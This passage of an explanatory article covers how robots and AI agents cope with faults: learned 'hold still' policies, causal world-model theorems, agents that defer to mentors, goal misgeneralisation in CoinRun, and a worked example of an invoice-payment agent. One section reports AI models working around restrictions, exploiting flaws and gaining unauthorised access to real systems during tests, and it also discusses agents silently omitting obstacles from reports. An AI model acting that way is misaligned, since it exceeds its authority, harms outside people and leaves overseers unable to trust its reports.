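The policy trains on these holding targets together with ordinary demonstrations of permitted tasks. It still completed 93 to 97 percent of the permitted tasks after this training, but forgot all of them when trained without the demonstrations. The table gives averages over three groups of tasks. Incidents include dropped and fallen objects.

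| Training | Finished the forbidden task after takeover | Physical incidents |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Push the policy away from the demonstrated actions | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Return the arm to its starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Hold still | 1.3% | 0% |

Pushing the policy away from the forbidden actions usually prevented the task but caused more incidents than the original policy did, because it never taught the robot what to do instead. Policies that learned to hold from examples taken only before the gripper closed would not start a forbidden task, but they finished 99 to 100 percent of those already under way. Policies trained on the same number of examples spread over the whole task finished 0.6 percent.

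The hold was less secure on one task, in which the robot held a bowl above a table. When the researchers doubled the observation time, the gripper was still touching the bowl in only 32.5 percent of runs, down from 72.5 percent. A simple scripted hold also kept objects closer to their original positions than the learned one, but the learned hold doesn't need a separate system to recognise the forbidden task.

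Liu and colleagues used only tasks for which holding still was a suitable response. In other tasks, a robot may need to put down an unstable object before it stops, and a humanoid in mid-stride cannot simply freeze. The experiments also tested forbidden tasks rather than faults, so they do not show that a robot with a broken sensor would hold still when it should.

### What an agent must know to handle a new fault

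Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent needs to know to handle many different changes without retraining. They measure its performance by *regret*, the difference between the average result of the best possible policy and that of the agent's own:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

Here U is the value of the outcome and E means the average. They prove that if an agent's regret is small after every change in a very large set, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its world, meaning which things affect which others and how strongly. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and a perfect agent's choices reveal the exact model. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret.

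A small example shows how choices can reveal a model. An inspector passes or rejects carts. Passing a cart earns 1 if its motor is cool and loses 4 if it is overheating, and rejecting it earns 0. An observer wants to know p, the probability that a broken fan makes the motor overheat. The observer tells the inspector that each cart will have a broken fan with probability m and will otherwise have a motor that someone has cooled. Passing a cart then earns, on average,

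m · [(1 − p) − 4p] + (1 − m) = 1 − 5·m·p

A perfect inspector stops passing carts when this falls below zero. If the inspector stops at m = 0.4, p must be 0.5. If the inspector's regret can be as high as 0.1, the same observation shows only that p is between 0.45 and 0.55. The proof similarly uses mixtures of changes to work out every causal link that matters to the outcome.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must do well after changes to any relevant variable, including random mixtures of changes, and the best decision must depend on the state of the world. The agent's decision must not affect the world, which is true of an inspector but not of a pilot. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), later work by Ceriscioli and Mohan extends the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the world. The theorem also excludes some finely balanced worlds in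 which a causal link has no effect on the average result.

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows what has changed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather and learns that its wind gauge has jammed at zero. A system that understands how the gauge works can ignore it and estimate the wind from its other measurements. One that has only learned to repeat the gauge's reading will keep reporting calm weather.

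Handling an unknown change takes at least as much knowledge as handling an announced one, because an agent that can handle a change without being told about it could also handle it if told. But even with a perfect causal model, the agent still has to identify which change has happened. As with the warehouse cart, a bad sensor and a weak motor can look the same, although the agent could use the model to find which extra measurement could separate them. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that keeps probabilities for both the current state and the possible changes, much as in Feldbaum's dual control.

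Adapting to a new fault is also harder than adapting to a new goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) combines the theorem with a later result and concludes that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changes in the world than to cope with new tasks in the same world.

The theorem covers agents that adapt without any practice in the new conditions, so Cully's robot does not contradict it. The robot had no model of its damage, but it made up for this with about eight trials. An agent that cannot run such trials has to learn the causal links beforehand, and records of normal operation may not be enough. If two readings always rise and fall together, for example, it is usually impossible to tell from the records alone which one affects the other. Engineers may have to change things deliberately during training, or build in what they already know about how the machine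 works.

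## AI agents that ask, stop or work around an obstacle

An agent that understands too little to handle a change can ask someone who knows more. Asking matters most when a mistake would be permanent. Most learning algorithms try every kind of action and keep what works, so their guarantees assume that the agent can recover from any error. If one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting disaster, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no learning method can reliably pick the right one. Theorists therefore give the agent a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy it can consult before acting.

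It is easier to build an agent that asks for help after it gets stuck. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (*When to Ask for Help*, 2022) trained agents to recognise states they cannot leave by themselves, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. The agents learn to avoid these states and to call a person if they reach one, so people don't have to watch constantly during training. Asking afterwards works well enough when a person can fix the problem, for example by putting back a fallen block, but not when the agent has already crashed.

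### A pessimist that defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that asks beforehand. It starts with a long list of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe, and how much reward it will get, after any sequence of actions. After each step, the agent updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a number β, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

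V = max over policies of [ min over those models of the expected reward ]

Suppose the warehouse cart reaches an unfamiliar ramp and has three models of it. The cart assigns 90 percent probability to the model in which the ramp is sound, 7 percent to the one in which it is sound but slow, and 3 percent to the one in which it collapses. If β is 0.95, the first two models are enough because they total 97 percent, and the cart crosses. If β is 0.98, the cart must also consider the third model, in which crossing ends all future reward. It then takes a known detour if there is one. If every option has a worst case of zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.

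The agent also asks the mentor when the mentor looks likely to do much better. It picks one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, weighted by probability, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn. If that reward exceeds V by more than a random margin, the agent asks.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

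(1 − β) / w

where w is the initial probability of one particular model on the list. This model matches the true world exactly until E happens, and after that it predicts no reward. Until E happens, no observation can tell the two apart, so the gloomy model never loses probability relative to the true one. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always counts this model and therefore always sees causing E as worthless.

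The designers do not have to list the disasters in the way that designers of a passive controller have to list the faults. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w is one in 100,000, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first would raise the probability of the true model and of its gloomy twin. If w rose to one in 200, a β of 0.99995 would be enough. The theory also requires the true world to be on the list of models, and nobody can do the calculation for a realistic list. Cohen and Hutter give no figure for how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

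### Why the questions can become rarer

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a measure of similarity instead of a list of world-models. At each step, the agent receives an input x, made up of n numbers, and either acts or asks. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe at that step. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these probabilities over all steps, so small risks add up. An agent that is safe on 99.9 percent of steps has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand of them. In ordinary learning theory, it is enough for the *average* loss per step to shrink. Here the *total* has to shrink. The regret is

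R = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (agent's chance)

The agent never observes μ and learns only from the mentor's answers. It can reuse an answer because of an assumption called *local generalisation*. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. In words, following advice from a similar situation adds little risk. If the mentor tells the cart how hard to brake with a 40-kilogram load, the same advice is almost right for 41 kilograms.

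Even with this assumption, no algorithm succeeds in general. Suppose the right action alternates across many narrow ranges of input, more than the agent can ask the mentor about. The agent then has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, but over enough steps the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The mentor's policy must therefore come from a family of rules simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use two standard measures of the family's complexity, and for one of them they also assume that the inputs do not cluster too tightly. Their algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and follows one drawn according to the weights. To keep mistakes rare, it occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. It also asks whenever the action it is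 about to take lacks support from an earlier answer in a similar situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, after T steps

regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1))

number of questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

Dividing the second bound by T gives the share of steps spent asking, T^(−1/(4n+2)), which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The cart asks less often over time because each answer also applies to similar situations. Suppose its only input is its load, from 0 to 100 kilograms, and loads within 5 kilograms of each other count as similar. Ten well-spaced answers then cover the whole range. After that, the similarity check triggers a question only when the cart proposes an action that the mentor has not recommended for a similar load. Longer runs need a stricter definition of "similar", so the number of questions keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of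 steps.

The decline can be extremely slow. With one input, the number of steps must grow by a factor of a million for the guaranteed share to fall tenfold. With ten inputs, it must grow by a factor of 10⁴². These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might need far fewer questions, but the theorem is of little use for a robot with a camera, which has many more inputs.

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward while avoiding permanent mistakes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can, under similar assumptions and without ever returning to the start. They compare the agent's reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state. The agent's average shortfall and the share of steps it spends asking both go to zero. Some earlier work compared the agent with the best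 it could do from wherever it had ended up. An agent that has already ruined everything does well by that measure, because nothing it does afterwards changes its reward.

### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

These guarantees depend on the quality of the mentor. If the mentor is safe on 99.9 percent of steps, both the mentor and an agent that matches it have a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use the agent. An agent can more easily make up for a mentor who is safe but mediocre. The 2025 paper cites a result by Kosoy (2019) in which the agent eventually earns the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

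The theory also assumes that the answer arrives before the agent has to act. A cart moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 metres while it waits ten seconds for a reply, so it has to ask early enough to stop safely if the reply is late. Replies are likely to be late when a whole fleet is asking, as in the San Francisco power cut. If nobody answers, all of the options left to Cohen and Hutter's agent can have a worst case of zero, which gives it no reason to prefer any of them. It would then need a fallback policy.

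An agent may not ask for help when a change does not show up in its inputs. If the warehouse floor becomes slippery and no sensor registers it, a 40-kilogram load still looks familiar, and the cart follows the old advice without asking. This breaks the assumption of local generalisation, because the old advice is no longer safe for the same input. A mentor who can see the floor would give new advice if asked, so occasional questions are worthwhile even when nothing looks new.

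### Competent at the wrong task

After its environment changes, a trained agent can stay skilful but pursue the wrong aim. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Their standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right earns the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers move the coin, the agent dodges the enemies, passes the coin and runs to the wall.

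*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. More varied training helps, though designers can vary only what they think to vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained on a video game with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect it wherever it was.

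Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could make up for having learned the wrong goal. They trained one agent on the ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played the random levels, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared the rules for when to ask at equal rates of asking.

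| When the agent asks | Result when the coin has moved |
|---|---|
| Never | Worst |
| When its action probabilities show low confidence (five versions) | Better than never asking, even with very few requests |
| When an anomaly detector finds its internal features unusual | Better than the confidence rules |
| At random, at a fixed rate | Clearly better than the confidence rules, and about as good as the detector |
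| By a rule learned on the test levels with the expert present | Far better than all the others, and better than the expert playing alone |

The confidence rules did badly because the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Until then, the level looked like an ordinary run to the right, so the agent's confidence stayed high. Random requests occurred throughout the level, and some came before the agent passed the coin.

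The last rule in the table is a benchmark, since a real agent could not train in advance on the changed conditions. Trinh and colleagues built two versions of it. The version that received the game's images asked on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The version that received only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1 percent of steps when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. During training, the agent could earn every reward without noticing the coin, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that its network probably does not represent the coin at all. If so, no measure of the agent's own uncertainty could reveal that the coin had moved.

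That experiment used one game and one training method. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, made up of grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. Their agents could take control back from the expert as well as hand it over, and they paid for help. On each step under the expert's control, the reward was

r = R − α · R̄

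where R is the ordinary reward, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is the price, from 0 to 1. At a price of 1, an agent that lets the expert do everything earns about nothing. Danesh and colleagues averaged each method's results over a range of prices, so it could not win by asking all the time.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen beforehand, again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. The confidence rules beat the anomaly detector in ten environments, so the ranking Trinh and colleagues found in CoinRun does not hold generally. Wibowo and colleagues similarly found that the ranking of learning methods depends on which part of the world has changed.

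To estimate the gap to the best possible rule, Danesh and colleagues trained one directly on the test tasks with the expert available. It did substantially better than the ordinary methods in ten of the 19 environments. Giving those methods perfect information for choosing their thresholds made little difference in most cases, so their weakness is the form of the rule. A single threshold on a single score cannot represent a rule such as "ask when there is a coin ahead".

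The benchmark is easier than real life in some ways. The experts are other programs, which never tire or misunderstand, and the penalty for getting help stays the same throughout a run. The researchers chose thresholds by simulating the test, with a weakened copy of the agent as the novice and the agent itself as the expert. They left out environments where this simulation did not resemble the real test, which probably makes the methods that depend on it look better than they are.

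### Changing the method or exceeding the authority

For an AI agent built on a language model, a change in the world is often a missing file, a redesigned website or a refused permission. Such changes are usually easy to detect because the software returns an error message. Deciding what the agent may do next is harder.

A person who gives an agent a task sets a goal and, explicitly or implicitly, the agent's *authority*, meaning the systems, data, money and people it may affect. The *method* is how the agent pursues the goal within those limits. If a report is missing from its usual folder, an agent that searches the rest of the project is only changing its method, but one that opens a colleague's private mailbox to find a copy is exceeding its authority, even if it has a working password.

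When an agent is refused permission, the cause is ambiguous, as it was with the warehouse cart's speed reading. An access token may have expired by accident, or someone may have decided that the agent should not have access. The error message can be identical in both cases. Trying other ways in does not reveal the cause, because a successful workaround shows only that the barrier was weak. The person who controls the access can tell the agent which it is in one sentence.

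An agent that learned from completed tasks may also have learned to prefer workarounds, because they often complete the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

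In more serious incidents, the models had been given a wrong description of their surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which an outside partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems. Actions allowed in the simulation were not allowed outside it, so the mistake changed what Claude was authorised to do even though its instructions stayed the same. An agent in that position needs to treat signs of a real network as evidence that the description may be wrong, and stop and ask.

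Some cases would have happened even with better information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

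Nine in 43 is about 21 percent, but that rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because the task was to break into a simulated network and the testers had switched off the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In the other investigation, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe as the four. An automated search can miss cases, and Anthropic's first, smaller search missed one of those four.

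### Agents that do not report, and agents that ask too often

An agent can stay within its limits and still leave its user badly informed by not mentioning an obstacle that blocked part of its work. This omission can do more harm than an open failure. For example, if an agent cannot find the March sales file and writes the annual summary from the other eleven months, the user may act on a total that leaves out March. If the agent mentioned the missing file, the user could correct the total in minutes.

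OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did. Its tests included a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. But an agent can stay within its scope by silently giving up, so such tests don't show whether it asks at the right time. To measure that, testers would have to count both the obstacles the agent should have raised but didn't and the questions it didn't need to ask. Danesh and colleagues' penalty for asking for help does this for game-playing agents.

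Needless questions waste people's time and can also make them check an agent's requests less carefully. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), lists two dangers of having people approve an agent's actions: *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading the requests, and *automation bias*, in which they trust the machine too readily. Suppose a manager can read 20 requests a day carefully and approves the rest unread. If the agent sends 20 requests in a day and one is dangerous, the manager will read it carefully. If the agent sends 200 in no particular order, the chance that the manager reads the dangerous one carefully falls to 10 percent.

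Approving an action is also harder than choosing one, which is what mentors do in the theory. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who would never wander into a disaster may still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. A manager who approves a long plan one step at a time faces this risk. It is often safer for the agent to describe the problem and let the manager decide what to do than to ask the manager to approve a finished plan.

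Syed and colleagues suggest matching safeguards to consequences. Their top tier covers healthcare and critical infrastructure, where harm is irreversible. The next tier covers financial accounts and code deployment, where harm is significant but recoverable, and the lowest covers looking up information. Nobody has yet tested their overall framework in practice, but the principle agrees with the decision threshold derived earlier, since the evidence an agent needs before acting alone should rise with the harm it could do. One agent may need several thresholds, because the same task can include both harmless searches and irreversible payments.

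### A payment tool that changes halfway through

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay 40 supplier invoices by 5 p.m. The agent may use one account, pay only suppliers on an approved list and spend up to £2,000 on each invoice. The first 23 payments succeed. At 2:12 p.m. the agent sends the 24th, for £1,250, and the payment tool returns an error. The amount field has a new name, and the tool now has a required field called "approver".

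The agent should first stop making payments. Pausing does no harm before 5 p.m., and it makes sense whether the cause is a routine update, a deliberate new control or a fraudulent copy of the tool.

The agent next makes checks that change nothing. It reads the account's transaction list to see whether the 24th payment went through despite the error, because retrying without checking could pay the supplier twice. It also compares the last few successful payments with their invoices, in case the change began earlier and only now produced an error. Then it looks up the tool's documentation at the address the company gave it and ignores any link in the error message. Syed and colleagues explain that language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read, so an attacker can hide commands in a web page or an email. An error message could contain such commands too.

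Suppose the documentation does not say whether the new field takes pounds or pence. If it takes pence and the agent enters 1250, the supplier gets £12.50. If it takes pounds and the agent enters 125000, the supplier gets £125,000, which is £123,750 too much. If all 17 unfinished payments were late, the company would lose £255 in fees, at £15 each. The agent should therefore prefer a delay unless the chance of the overpayment is below about 0.2 percent, assuming the company could not get the money back and no other limit would stop the payment.

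The agent can settle the question with a reversible test. If the tool lets users save a draft without sending it, the agent can create one, read the amount and payee on the summary page, and delete it. It should first confirm that the new version still keeps drafts unsent, because a software update can change what a button does. Similarly, damage on Alaska 261 made a normally reversible switch irreversible. Sending a real one-penny payment would also reveal the unit, but the agent could not undo it, and nobody has authorised it.

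If only the name and unit of the amount field had changed, the agent could now continue by itself. It would send one payment, check it in the transaction list, send the rest, and mention the change in its final report. The user's permission already covers this change of method.

The agent has to ask about the approver field, however. It may know the finance manager's name from earlier invoices, and entering it would probably make the tool work, but the record would then show an approval that the manager never gave. Borrowing a colleague's login or paying from a second account that lacks the new field would also exceed the agent's authority. The company may have introduced the field to put a person in charge of each payment, and the agent can't find that out by experiment.

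It should send one message about all 17 payments, through its usual channel to the person who set the task. A useful message might contain the following:

| Part of the report | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Progress | 23 of 40 invoices paid; list attached |
| What changed | At 2:12 p.m. the tool renamed the amount field and began to require an approver; full error text attached |
| What is uncertain | The 24th payment, for £1,250, is not in the transaction list but could still be pending |
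| What it tested | One draft, which showed the right amount and payee; deleted afterwards |
| What it has not done | No payments since the error, and no name entered as approver |
| The decision needed | Did the company introduce this field? If so, who should approve the remaining payments? |
| Deadline and default | 5 p.m.; without an answer the payments will stay on hold, at a cost of up to £255 in late fees |

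In the message, the agent separates what it observed from what it does not know. The warning screen on Air France 447, by contrast, listed lost functions without giving their cause. In the question about the new field, the agent asks for something that the recipient probably knows and that it cannot discover itself. If the agent wrote only "payment failed, please advise", the recipient would have to repeat all the agent's checks, probably with less time.

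Under the default in the last row, if the mentor doesn't reply, the agent keeps the payments on hold and does not treat silence as permission. This works because late fees are small. If the payments were for wages or a hospital's medicines, the people setting the task should name a second contact in advance and say what the agent may do if neither contact answers.

When the reply comes, the agent should read the transaction list again before it pays anyone. The 24th payment may have cleared in the meantime, or the manager may have paid some of the invoices by hand.
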